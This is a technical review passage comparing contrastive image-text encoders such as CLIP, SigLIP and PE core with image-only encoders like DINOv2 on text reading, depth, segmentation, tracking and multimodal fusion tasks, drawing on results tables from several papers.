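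CLIP encoders mostly stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while the image-only encoders kept improving and overtook them on average at five billion. After eight billion training examples, an image-only encoder with seven billion parameters scored 39.4 on text and charts, compared with 21.2 for the released DINOv2, even though DINOv2 used higher-resolution images. DINOv2's poor text reading is therefore weak evidence that encoders can't learn to read text from image-only training, though the new encoder was also much larger.

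A smaller comparison gave similar results. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.5 per cent on reading text in images with the CLIP encoder and 40.0 per cent with DINO. On general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts, the two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other.

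With the same encoders, linear probes identified car models with 74.7 per cent accuracy from CLIP and 54.1 per cent from DINO, and bird species with 52.3 and 43.0 per cent. These results are some evidence against the idea that captions make CLIP insensitive to fine detail. Captions often name the model or species, so learning the small differences between them helps CLIP match images to captions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also compared image pairs that only one encoder represented as similar. CLIP tended to group images by object or by the text in them, and DINO by colour and style. Some pairs were similar only in CLIP and others only in DINO, so a version of MMVP built from the DINO pairs would presumably make DINO appear unable to distinguish the images.

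If CLIP's objective had removed much useful visual detail, image-only encoders trained on the same images should do much better on questions about that detail. At two billion parameters, they scored 1.4 points higher. But question answering may hide differences between encoders. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, DINOv2's large lead in point matching disappeared once a language model had to give the answers. The matched comparisons therefore put an upper limit on how much CLIP's objective reduces performance in this kind of system, but they can't establish how much information the features contain.

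### When discarding image detail helps

Extra detail can also be unhelpful. Almudévar and colleagues tested this in image captioning with their penalty on the distance between paired embeddings, which is meant to remove information that the image and text don't share. They trained a Q-Former, a connector that condenses image features into a few vectors, to work with a frozen language model. They combined a contrastive loss with a captioning loss and varied the penalty's weight $\beta$. The retrieval columns give the percentage of searches in which the right match came first.

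| Penalty weight $\beta$ | CIDEr | Image-to-text retrieval (%) | Text-to-image retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6 | 47.1 |

A moderate penalty improved the captions and made retrieval slightly worse, while the strongest penalty hurt both. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that image embeddings can contain fine details that the language model has not learned to interpret. They think this leads the model to describe things that aren't in the picture. In one example, the model without the penalty described a cat on "a bed with a white blanket", and the model with $\beta=0.1$ mentioned only the bed. This explanation fits the evidence that language models often use image features poorly.

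The gain of 1.3 CIDEr points is small but larger than the reported spread between runs of 0.2 to 0.3. Captioning is also the task most likely to benefit from such a penalty. A caption's CIDEr score rises when it mentions what people usually mention, so losing a detail that people leave out doesn't lower the score. Retrieval also depends on what images and captions share, so its decline suggests that the penalty damaged some of the shared information too. The researchers did not measure how much unshared information remained in these embeddings, so the improvement could have come from closer alignment with text rather than the removal of image detail.

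## Depth, segmentation and other image tasks that captions rarely describe

Captions rarely mention how far away a wall is, which way a surface faces or exactly where an object's outline runs. Researchers can test an encoder for these properties without a language model, usually by probing its frozen patch features. On most of these tests, encoders trained with captions do worse than the best encoders trained on images alone. But the gap varies greatly between studies, and the middle layers of one large contrastive encoder predict depth better than any layer of DINOv2.

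### An early comparison

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested released encoders on estimating depth, estimating surface direction and matching points between views. For the first two tasks, they trained a small nonlinear network on features from several layers of each frozen encoder. The network estimated depth in metres for the indoor scenes in the NYUv2 dataset, and relative depth from 0 to 1 for the photographed objects in the NAVI dataset. The table gives root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, DeiT III is a vision transformer trained to classify labelled images, and Stable Diffusion generates images from text.

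| Model | Training data | Depth error, NYUv2 (m) | Depth error, NAVI | Surface direction error, NYUv2 (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 400 million image–text pairs | 0.945 | 0.199 | 35.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | WebLI images and text | 0.719 | 0.157 | 35.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | LAION images and text | 0.529 | 0.129 | 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, classifier | ImageNet-22k with labels | 0.511 | 0.134 | 35.4 |
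| DeiT III ViT-B | ImageNet-22k with labels | 0.424 | 0.096 | 29.4 |
| MAE ViT-B | ImageNet-1k images | 0.660 | 0.157 | 30.3 |
| DINO ViT-B | ImageNet-1k images | 0.507 | 0.104 | 28.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 142 million selected images | 0.331 | 0.076 | 22.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | LAION images and text | 0.480 | 0.109 | 24.7 |

The network learned little more from CLIP's features than rough rules, such as that the floor is close to the camera. The training images don't seem to be the cause, because a CLIP vision transformer trained on LAION, which Stable Diffusion also learned from, did about as badly (0.935). DINOv2 had an advantage on this test because its developers used NYUv2, among other datasets, to select its training images.

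CLIP's training objective, which El Banani and colleagues suspect as the cause, can't by itself explain the model's poor depth result. With the objective and the LAION data unchanged, replacing the vision transformer with a ConvNeXt reduced the depth error from 0.935 to 0.529. The resulting model also beat the ConvNeXt trained on class labels on two of the three measures.

The researchers matched points between two views by pairing the patches with the most similar features, without training a probe. Encoders trained with captions did poorly on this task too. But every encoder struggled when the camera had moved far, so failures at wide angles are weak evidence about the effect of captions. For example, one convolutional image-only encoder matched 61 per cent of points correctly when the viewpoint changed by less than 15 degrees, and 10 per cent when it changed by more than 60.

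### How far behind is CLIP?

Later measurements suggest that this comparison exaggerated CLIP's weakness. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also trained a nonlinear network to predict depth on NYUv2. It reports an error of 0.397 for the last layer of CLIP ViT-L, whereas El Banani and colleagues got 0.945 for the same model. The two studies almost agree on DINOv2 ViT-L, with errors of 0.308 and 0.309. CLIP's error is therefore 29 per cent higher than DINOv2's in *Perception Encoder*, but about three times as high in El Banani and colleagues' study. Neither paper explains the conflict. A general difference in scoring would have affected DINOv2 as well, so the cause is more likely to be how one study extracted or scaled CLIP's features.

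*DepthCues* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It used only a linear probe on the last layer's patch features and measured the percentage of correct depth estimates on NYUv2. SigLIP scored 73.7 per cent and DINO 72.3. El Banani and colleagues used a more flexible probe, which should have scored higher. It did for DINO, at 80.4 per cent, but SigLIP scored 63.8 per cent, about ten points lower than with the linear probe.

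CLIP scored only 44.2 per cent in *DepthCues*, but that probe may not have worked properly. A linear classifier on the same patch features identified 0.59 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. *DepthCues* attributes this to leaving out CLIP's summary vector. But a linear probe by Bolya and colleagues labelled objects reasonably well from the patch features of a larger CLIP model, so patch features can carry information about categories.

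### Larger and newer encoders

Bolya and colleagues compared many encoders on tracking, segmentation and depth estimation. For tracking, they followed objects through videos by matching patch features, without further training. For segmentation, they trained a linear layer to label each part of a picture and scored how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. PE core is their own contrastive model. The table gives each encoder's score at its last layer, then at its best layer. Higher is better for tracking and segmentation, and lower for depth error.

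| Encoder | Parameters | Training images | Test resolution (pixels) | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 400 million | 224 | 37.1 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 39.4 | 0.397 / 0.366 |
| SigLIP So400m | 0.4 billion | 10 billion | 384 | 36.3 / 48.7 | 38.3 / 40.1 | 0.369 / 0.339 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 0.4 billion | 10 billion | 512 | 45.3 / 51.4 | 42.9 / 44.0 | 0.329 / 0.306 |
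| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 384 | 38.8 / 43.5 | 41.3 / 42.1 | 0.324 / 0.302 |
| PE core G | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 448 | 42.8 / 56.8 | 38.6 / 41.5 | 0.309 / 0.249 |
| AIMv2-3B | 2.7 billion | 7.2 billion | 448 | 29.3 / 54.7 | 31.9 / 41.6 | 0.326 / 0.311 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 142 million | 448 | 58.2 / 58.7 | 47.3 / 47.3 | 0.308 / 0.297 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 448 | 58.5 / 58.5 | 48.4 / 48.7 | 0.290 / 0.279 |

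DINOv2 is clearly better at segmentation than contrastive models, even those with several times as many parameters. In depth estimation, the newer caption-trained models come close to it. The error from PE core's last layer is 7 per cent higher than DINOv2 ViT-g's, but the error from its best layer is 11 per cent lower than that from DINOv2's best layer.

Comparisons that use only the last layer don't show this difference. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a successor to DINOv2, compares its model's patch features with those of SigLIP 2 and PE core, taking every encoder's features from the last layer. In the table above, using the last layer instead of the best one lowers PE core's tracking score by 14 points but doesn't lower DINOv2 ViT-g's. A ranking of last layers therefore depends partly on where in the network each encoder has its best spatial features. It is still a fair test for users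 who take the last layer by default.

Recent work continues both approaches. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) tests segmentation and depth with linear probes on the encoder's output, which measures how directly usable the features are. *SPACE-CLIPv2* (2026) instead designs a decoder to estimate depth from a frozen CLIP. It describes CLIP's patch features as coarse and biased towards object categories, which makes the decoder's design especially important.

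### Where spatial detail weakens inside the network

PE core has 50 layers. Its best layer for tracking is the 32nd, for depth the 39th and for segmentation the 44th. Bolya and colleagues found that up to layer 32, each patch draws information mainly from nearby patches. From layer 33 on, a few background patches become "global tokens" that every other patch draws on. They interpret the later layers as a decoder that assembles a description of the whole picture. Tracking gets worse immediately because it depends on matching each location precisely, while depth and segmentation still benefit from some of the global information.

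This is strong evidence that contrastive image-text training can produce good spatial features, but weaker evidence about ordinary CLIP models. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L gains little from using a middle layer, and even its best segmentation score is eight points below that of a DINOv2 model of the same size, though CLIP's images were half as wide.

PE core's training also included an image-only objective. For one-sixteenth of each batch, Bolya and colleagues hid some patches and trained the encoder to give them the same output features as when they were visible. To find out what had improved the spatial features, they tested object detection on a series of ViT-L models, adding one change to the training recipe at a time. Together, the changes raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points. Progressively increasing the image resolution during training helped considerably, as did cropping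 the images and varying their brightness. They added both before the hidden-patch objective, so it can't explain the whole improvement.

Larger batches and a different optimiser helped the models fit the contrastive loss, but did not improve the best layer for detection. The last layer stopped improving early in the series. Bolya and colleagues suggest this is why earlier researchers found that larger CLIP models were no better at such tasks.

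Other training objectives produce a similar decline. AIMv2, which was trained partly to generate captions, loses even more tracking performance by its last layer than PE core does. DINOv2 has the opposite weakness, as its performance on reading text peaks in the middle layers and then drops. *DepthCues* found the same pattern with nonlinear probes on three encoders of the same size. The probes predicted which of two textured regions was farther away and whether a shadow belonged to an object. The table gives their validation accuracy in per cent.

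| Encoder and task | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, texture and distance | 76.7 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 61.7 |
| DeiT, texture and distance | 79.9 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 62.5 |
| DINO, texture and distance | 80.0 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| SigLIP, shadows | 80.9 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 71.7 |
| DeiT, shadows | 83.5 | 87.0 | 73.4 | 66.4 |
| DINO, shadows | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 81.9 |

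SigLIP and DeiT declined by a similar amount, although SigLIP learned from captions and DeiT from class labels. Both were trained to recognise what a picture shows, so the decline seems to come from the final layers specialising in the training task, an effect that isn't limited to contrastive learning.

The network computes its last layer from the earlier ones, so the last layer can't contain anything about the picture that they lack. It may still hold the spatial detail in a form that these probes can't easily recover. The good results from the middle layers therefore show that the encoder extracted this detail and then either discarded it or made it harder to use.

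Bolya and colleagues also tried to bring the detail back to the output. They trained PE core's last layer to reproduce the features of its own layer 41, with many patches hidden. This worked well for detection, depth and segmentation, but less well for tracking. Training the last layer to reproduce region outlines from a separate segmentation model, SAM 2.1, improved tracking but made everything else worse. With both targets, the last layer's segmentation score rose from 38.6 to 48.9 and its tracking score from 42.8 to 61.5, while its depth error fell from 0.309 to 0.275. SAM 2.1 supplied some new information about outlines, so the gains don't all come from detail that PE core already had.

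The problem is smaller for users who can fine-tune the whole encoder. When Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned encoders for object detection, PE core scored 57.0 and DINOv2 ViT-g 57.2. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L scored 54.0 and DINOv2 ViT-L 55.7. Fine-tuning can teach an encoder to extract detail from the pixels again, so these scores are weak evidence of what the original features contained.

### Adding other objectives to image-text training

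If the contrastive loss doesn't reward spatial detail, adding an objective that does should help. *SLIP* (2021), an early attempt at this, made separate views of each image for an image-text loss and an image-only loss, and passed them all through the same image encoder.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds several objectives in stages. Training starts with SigLIP's pair-by-pair loss and a text decoder that reads the patch features before the model combines them into one embedding. The decoder learns to write captions, to predict the box around the region a phrase describes, and to describe the region inside a given box. An automatic detector supplies the boxes. These tasks therefore train the patch features directly, using text about location that web captions lack.

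After 80 per cent of training, two image-only objectives join these. The first is self-distillation, which uses a second copy of the encoder as a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher sees the whole picture, the student sees eight smaller crops, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. *TIPSv2* (2026), which uses a loss of this kind, writes it as

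$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}h_t\big(f_t(I)\big)^{\top}\log h_s\big(f_s(I_i)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the picture and $I_i$ is one of its $M$ crops. The encoders $f_t$ and $f_s$ belong to the teacher and the student, and $h_t$ and $h_s$ turn their embeddings into probabilities. The loss rewards the student for predicting the teacher's encoding of the whole picture from a part of it. It gives little reward for encoding a detail in one corner that no other part of the picture predicts.

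The second image-only objective is masked prediction, in which the student receives the picture with half of its patches hidden and predicts the teacher's features at each hidden location. Predicting the features of a hidden part of a chair leg, for example, is easier with information about where the leg enters and leaves the hidden area. This objective acts on individual patches, so it favours features that capture how neighbouring parts of a picture fit together.

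Tschannen and colleagues apply the image-only objectives to altered copies of the images and the image-text losses to the originals, so that the alterations don't harm the match with text. They also weight the image-only objectives differently for each model size to balance performance on whole-image and spatial tasks, which suggests that the objectives conflict to some extent.

In Bolya and colleagues' tests of the 0.4-billion-parameter models, SigLIP 2's last layer beat SigLIP's by 9.0 points in tracking and 4.6 in segmentation, and its depth error was 11 per cent lower. But SigLIP 2 also ran at a higher resolution, and it added the decoder and the image-only objectives together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

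Two image-only models in El Banani and colleagues' study come closer to showing the effect of adding a single loss. DINO matches embeddings of whole pictures and crops, and iBOT adds masked prediction of patch features. Both are vision transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet-1k. On NYUv2, depth error is 0.507 for DINO and 0.464 for iBOT, and surface direction error is 28.4 degrees for DINO and 26.9 for iBOT. On NAVI, their depth errors are nearly the same. The models were developed separately, so other details of training may also differ. Still, most of DINO's advantage over CLIP in that study existed without any loss on individual patches.

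*TIPS* (2024) adds self-distillation, masked prediction and synthetic captions to contrastive training. It finds that the synthetic captions improve performance on spatial tasks and complement the two added training objectives. The model produces two whole-image embeddings, one matched to web captions and the other to synthetic captions, so the second can learn the spatial relationships that synthetic captions describe without also having to match web text. Part of the improvement therefore comes from increasing the information that images and captions share.

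### Refining CLIP with an image generator

Two methods add detail after CLIP's training has finished. They use diffusion models, which generate pictures by repeatedly removing noise.

*Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better* (2024) introduces DIVA, which adds noise to a picture and gives the noisy version to a pretrained diffusion model along with CLIP's features of the original. The diffusion model predicts the noise without a caption, so any extra help has to come from CLIP's features. DIVA keeps the diffusion model frozen and adjusts only CLIP's image encoder to make the predictions more accurate, which directly rewards the encoder for capturing details that help reconstruct the picture. The paper reports better perception of visual detail without much damage to zero-shot performance.

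*un²CLIP* (2025) trains CLIP's image encoder to invert a trained unCLIP generator, which produces a picture from a CLIP image embedding. The encoder learns to produce embeddings from which the generator can better recover the original picture. Because the generator takes embeddings from the original CLIP space as input, this training also helps keep the refined embeddings matched to text. The refined encoder improves open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model outlines whatever objects a user names, and language models that use it do better on questions about visual detail.

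Both results support the idea that CLIP's training did not reward the encoder for keeping some useful detail. If matching text required discarding that detail, we would expect adding it back to badly damage zero-shot performance. However, neither method shows whether the original features lacked the detail, because the refined encoder can extract it again from the pixels. Training with the generators also introduces a bias, since it rewards only details that they can use to generate an image.

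### Is the loss to blame, or pooling and resolution?

Some researchers blame weak patch features more on pooling, the step that reduces each image to a single vector, than on CLIP's contrastive loss. In a standard CLIP vision transformer, the last layer's patch outputs don't contribute to that vector, so training doesn't directly optimize them. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) makes a similar argument about contrastive image-text training in general. It also reports stronger patch features from an encoder trained without false pairs, which suggests that the form of the loss matters too.

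SigLIP and PE core connect their patch features directly to the loss through attention pooling, which computes the embedding as a weighted combination of all the last layer's patch features. Their tracking scores still drop by 12 and 14 points between the best layer and the last, compared with 2 points for OpenAI's CLIP, so the lack of a direct connection is probably not the main problem. The connection may even encourage the last layer to spread global information across patches. The type of pooling does affect where spatial features are strongest, since adding attention pooling moved the best layer closer to the output in Bolya and colleagues' series of models.

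Results for other encoders also show that pooling is an incomplete explanation. DINO and DeiT both train on one output per picture or crop, yet they had much lower depth errors than CLIP in El Banani and colleagues' tests. *un²CLIP*'s generator also uses a single image embedding, and training through that embedding improved segmentation. A loss on one vector can therefore produce good patch features if predicting that vector requires them.

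The problem may lie more in global tokens than in pooling generally. *DeCLIP* (2025) reports similar "proxy" tokens in CLIP but not in image-only encoders, whose patches relate more closely to other patches with the same meaning. Bolya and colleagues cite work that found global tokens in all modern vision transformers above a certain size, and they also observed them in SAM 2.1. Both groups found that these tokens disturb local features, but they disagree about whether CLIP's training in particular causes them.

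Simple averaging removes some of the disturbance. *Refining CLIP's Spatial Awareness* (2025) averaged the patch features that a frozen CLIP produced for 32 modified versions of an image. This improved unsupervised segmentation by 2 percentage points, and the features followed object outlines more closely. CLIP can therefore supply more spatial detail than a single pass shows, although the encoder may also extract new detail from each modified version.

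Low resolution is a simpler explanation for some of CLIP's results. At 224 pixels, CLIP ViT-L divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, while DINOv2 at 448 pixels uses a 32-by-32 grid. Within the SigLIP 2 family, the 0.4-billion-parameter model at 512 pixels beats the 1.1-billion-parameter model at 384 pixels in tracking and segmentation. The larger model is slightly better at depth, which depends less on exact outlines. The smaller model's advantage may not come from resolution alone, because Tschannen and colleagues also gave the image-only objectives twice as much weight when training it.

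Resolution can't explain the whole difference between contrastive and image-only encoders. Bolya and colleagues tested PE core and DINOv2 ViT-g with the same image and patch sizes, and DINOv2's last layer still scored 9.8 points higher in segmentation. Using each model's best layer reduced that lead only to 7.2 points, but it nearly closed the gap in tracking and reversed the gap in depth. Segmentation is the strongest remaining evidence that contrastive training makes encoders worse at spatial tasks, though these two models were also trained on different images.

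## Tasks that need information from both modalities

For some tasks, the answer lies partly in each modality or only in their combination. For example, the words "lovely weather" become sarcastic when paired with a photograph of heavy rain. If contrastive training discards what the modalities don't share, a classifier that receives both embeddings should do badly on such tasks. Most tests of this use robot sensors, medical records, satellite data or video clips. The tests that use images and text cover film genres, questions about rendered scenes, and retrieval. Training a model to keep unshared information often improves results. But the newer methods also tend to change how the modalities are combined, and some of the worst results for CLIP-style training may come from poorly trained baselines.

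### Rewarding what the modalities don't share

The simplest remedy is to add a within-modality loss to the cross-modal one. This added loss trains each encoder to match two randomly altered versions of the same input, as SLIP does for images. Any detail that survives the alterations helps the encoder match them, whether or not it is also present in the other modality.

FactorCL, the method Liang and colleagues propose, gives each modality one embedding for shared information and another for unique information. For the unique part of an image $X_1$ with text $X_2$, it estimates

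$$I(X_1;X_1')-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid X_1',X_2')$$

where $X_1'$ and $X_2'$ are altered versions that should keep only what the task needs. The first term counts the information that survives the alteration. The second subtracts what the image shares with the text, and the third adds back any shared information that the alterations had already removed.

The subtracted term needs an upper bound so that the expression never overstates the unique information. FactorCL computes this bound from a trained contrastive model's scores, as their average over true pairs minus their average over mismatched pairs. The bound can be very loose. In the toy data with 3 per cent caption errors, image and caption share 1.22 units of information (using natural logarithms), but the bound is 3.29 even with ideal scores. The whole image contains only 2.77 units, so if the alterations preserve shape and colour,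 the estimate of its unique information is negative, even though only the image contains the colour. Dufumier and colleagues also warn that errors can accumulate across FactorCL's estimates.

They also object to the alterations. If a caption reads "a yellow flower", randomly changing the colours in the picture destroys something the two share, so FactorCL has to choose its alterations to suit each pair. Their own method, CoMM, instead trains on the pair as a whole:

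1. Each modality has its own encoder, and a small transformer fuses the encoders' outputs into a single vector.
2. Training creates two randomly altered versions of each pair, and the network fuses each version into a vector, $Z'$ and $Z''$.
3. The network also processes the pair with one modality masked, which gives a vector $Z_1$ for the first modality alone and $Z_2$ for the second.
4. InfoNCE trains the network to match $Z'$ with $Z''$, and to match each single-modality vector with both of them.

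The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoMM}}=-\hat I(Z',Z'')-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\hat I(Z_i,Z')+\hat I(Z_i,Z'')\Big]$$

where $\hat I$ is the InfoNCE estimate of mutual information. After training, the network fuses the unaltered pair, and a linear probe makes predictions from the result.

This loss, unlike CLIP's, rewards encoding the colour of a red square captioned only "square", because the square is still red in both altered versions of the pair.

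CoMM's theory assumes that $I(X;X')=I(X;Y)$, so an altered pair $X'$ shares exactly as much information with the original pair $X$ as the task $Y$ requires. No single set of alterations can satisfy this for every task. In the toy data, alterations that keep shape and colour preserve four bits, but recognising shapes requires only two. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) adds the condition that matters most for preserving information, $I(X';Y)=I(X;Y)$, under which the altered pair keeps all the information the original had about the task. This condition can hold for many tasks at once. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, CoMM's guarantee also requires a sufficiently flexible network and training that reaches the optimum.

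Training falls short of that guarantee on synergy. In Dufumier and colleagues' controlled tests, a network trained with only the single-modality terms learned shared and unique features but no synergy. With only the fused term, it learned all three, but slowly. Even with the complete loss, CoMM detected a synergistic rule only 71.4 per cent of the time in *InfMasking*'s results, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

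*SynCo* is meant to improve on this. It fits a linear model that predicts the fused vector from the single-modality vectors, then applies an extra contrastive loss to what the linear model fails to predict. Yarici and AlRegib report a gain in synergy of about 6 points over their baseline. Their theorem assumes that the linear prediction contains no synergistic information, which can be false. In the earlier task of judging whether a square's colour disagrees with a colour word, a linear model can predict a fused vector that stores the colour and the word separately, and together these determine the answer. Yarici and AlRegib check their assumption with linear probes, which can't detect synergistic information in this form. The extra loss may help mainly by putting that information into a form that a linear probe can detect.

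### Robot sensors, medical records and video clips

Dufumier and colleagues compared four kinds of training on datasets from MultiBench, a collection of multimodal benchmarks. The robot task is to predict the position of the robot's hand, and its scores are mean squared errors ($\times 10^{-4}$), so lower is better. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. All scores come from linear probes on frozen features.

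| Task | Data | Cross-modal loss | Cross-modal and within-modality | FactorCL | CoMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand position | Camera and robot sensors | 33.1 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| Medical prediction (MIMIC) | Tables and time series | 66.7 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Sentiment (MOSI) | Video clips | 47.8 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | Video clips | 50.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
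| Sarcasm (MUStARD) | Video clips | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 63.9 |

The robot task gives the clearest evidence that a cross-modal loss can discard useful information, or at least encode it in a form that can't be recovered with a linear probe. Adding a within-modality loss achieved about 90% of CoMM's improvement, so most of that improvement didn't require CoMM's fused training. FactorCL did worse than this addition, despite its more elaborate objective.

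On the medical records, all four methods scored within two points of each other. A version of FactorCL trained with labels scored higher, at 76.8 per cent, so the records contain additional information that none of the label-free methods made available to a linear probe.

In a second robot task, predicting whether the hand is touching something, adding a sensor helped more than changing the objective. With two sensors, the cross-modal loss scored 84.4 per cent and CoMM scored 88.1. With three, CoMM scored 94.2 and CMC, an older contrastive method for multiple views, scored 94.1.

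The large differences on video clips are less reliable. Dufumier and colleagues ran CoMM themselves but copied the scores they compare it with from Liang and colleagues. Choi and Kwak report much better results for CLIP-style training and FactorCL on the same three datasets, also using linear probes. The table shows both sets of scores, and the newer set uses the better of two FactorCL variants.

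| Task | Cross-modal loss, copied scores | Cross-modal loss, newer scores | FactorCL, copied scores | FactorCL, newer scores | CoMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.8 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Humour | 50.1 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| Sarcasm | 53.5 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 63.9 |

CoMM's lead over a cross-modal loss shrinks from 19.7 points to 3.3 on sentiment and from 13.0 to 0.4 on humour when the newer scores for that loss are used. These smaller leads are only rough estimates, because the two papers may have used different encoders or settings. But they make it hard to attribute the original baseline's chance-level humour score to the contrastive objective.

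Another result in Choi and Kwak's table weakens the case for a large loss. The first stage of their method combines cross-modal and within-modality InfoNCE. Compared with CLIP-style training, it was slightly better on humour and sarcasm but slightly worse on sentiment, including on MOSEI, a larger dataset (75.8 against 76.9 per cent). Their full method did better than CLIP-style training on all four datasets, but its later stages use class labels to choose which parts of the network to activate.

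The strongest earlier method in that table comes from *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (2024). The method first trains shared embeddings with InfoNCE and a term that pulls each pair together, then trains separate encoders for the modality-specific information. It beat CLIP-style training by 0.6 to 1.5 points on three of the datasets and by 5.6 points on the sarcasm dataset, where results varied most between runs.

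### Film genres from posters and plots

The best image–text test in Dufumier and colleagues' paper uses MM-IMDb, a dataset of film posters and plot descriptions. A linear classifier on frozen features predicts which of 23 genres apply to each film. The score is weighted F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned genres and gives common genres more weight.

| Features | Weighted F1 (%) |
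|---|---|
| Released CLIP, poster only | 51.5 |
| Released CLIP, plot only | 51.0 |
| Released CLIP, poster and plot | 58.9 |
| CLIP after further contrastive training on the films | 54.5 |
| SLIP after further training on the films | 56.5 |
| CoMM, starting from CLIP | 61.5 |
| Released BLIP-2, another vision-language model | 57.4 |
| CoMM, starting from BLIP-2 | 64.8 |

The released CLIP model scored over 7 points higher with posters and plots together than with either alone. Its poster and plot embeddings must therefore contain somewhat different information about genre, or at least lead to different errors. This doesn't show that CLIP kept information that its training didn't reward. OpenAI trained it on web captions, not plot summaries, and a caption for a film poster may well mention the genre, so training may have rewarded keeping that information.

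Further contrastive training on the films lowered CLIP's score by 4.4 points. Dufumier and colleagues interpret this as evidence that learning redundant information doesn't help predict genre. That fits the idea that training a model to match posters to plots makes it lose other useful details. But they also suggest that released CLIP did well because its original training data were large and varied, and continued training on a much narrower dataset could have damaged its features whatever the objective. SLIP also ended below released CLIP, despite its added image-only loss.

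CoMM beat released CLIP by 2.6 points when it started from the same encoders. The paper's headline margin of 5.8 points comes from starting with BLIP-2. The fusion transformer may account for part of the 2.6-point gain. In the same researchers' controlled tests, replacing the transformer with linear fusion lowered accuracy on unique features from 87.8 to 81.5 per cent, with the training objective unchanged. Without a comparison to a nonlinear classifier on released CLIP's image and text embeddings, we can't tell how much of CoMM's advantage comes from its features and how much from combining them better.

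Dufumier and colleagues also suggest that predicting a movie's genre requires synergy, because the poster and plot together predict it much better than either alone. But the same improvement would occur if the poster and plot each provided separate clues.

### How much alignment is too much?

These comparisons change several things at once. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2026), in *To Align or Not to Align*, varied only the strength of alignment. They trained one encoder per modality to predict labels and added a contrastive loss with weight $\lambda$:

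$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

They then measured how accurately each encoder predicted the labels by itself. In their synthetic data, they chose how many of the features behind the label appeared in both modalities, from none to eight. They also used three real datasets, MOSEI, MUStARD and AV-MNIST, which pairs images of digits with audio. For all three, they used partial information decomposition to estimate redundant, unique and synergistic information.

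| Data and encoder | Redundant information | Unique to that modality | Effect of stronger alignment on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 or 2 features | Most or all of the rest | Falls |
| Synthetic | 4 features | The rest | Peaks at $\lambda$ of 0.4 to 0.6, then falls |
| Synthetic | 6 or 8 features | Few or none | Rises, then levels off |
| AV-MNIST, images | 0.170 | 0.970 | Falls slightly, then partly recovers |
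| AV-MNIST, audio | 0.170 | 0.030 | Rises slightly |
| MOSEI, text paired with video | 0.123 | 0.163 | Peaks at $\lambda$ of 0.75, then falls slightly |
| MOSEI, video paired with text | 0.123 | 0.001 | Generally rises |
| MUStARD, video paired with audio | 0.140 | 0.020 | Rises from 54 to 62% |
| MUStARD, audio paired with video | 0.140 | 0.010 | Rises from 58 to 66% |

The synthetic results support the claim that the best alignment strength depends on redundancy. They also fit the explanation that shared and unique features compete for space, since the encoders' hidden layers had only 12 dimensions. The results from real data show a similar trend, but the harm is small. Even for digit images, which have far more unique than redundant information, stronger alignment lowered accuracy only slightly.

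Most of the task information in MUStARD is synergistic (estimated synergy 0.20). No single-modality encoder can capture that part, so Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the small amount of redundancy. Alignment might also have reduced overfitting on a small dataset. Choi and Kwak's CLIP-style baseline had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs on MUStARD, so a gain of 8 points is suggestive but not conclusive.

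Fang and colleagues also trained their encoders on labels, which favors keeping information unique to one modality when the task needs it. CLIP's training doesn't favor keeping this information, so the best value of $\lambda$ in these experiments doesn't carry over to CLIP.

Thoreau and colleagues trained a small model on real satellite data to identify tree species from a series of radar images and a series of optical images. Training accuracy was the same at every weight they tried for the alignment loss. They attribute this to the radar images adding nothing to the optical ones. A model trained only on optical images had a training accuracy 20 points higher than one trained only on radar, so the radar encoder could copy the optical features without lowering training accuracy. If so, the experiment isn't evidence that alignment preserves useful unshared information, because there may have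 been none to lose. As in their synthetic experiment, the alignment loss was not contrastive, and they did not measure accuracy on new images.

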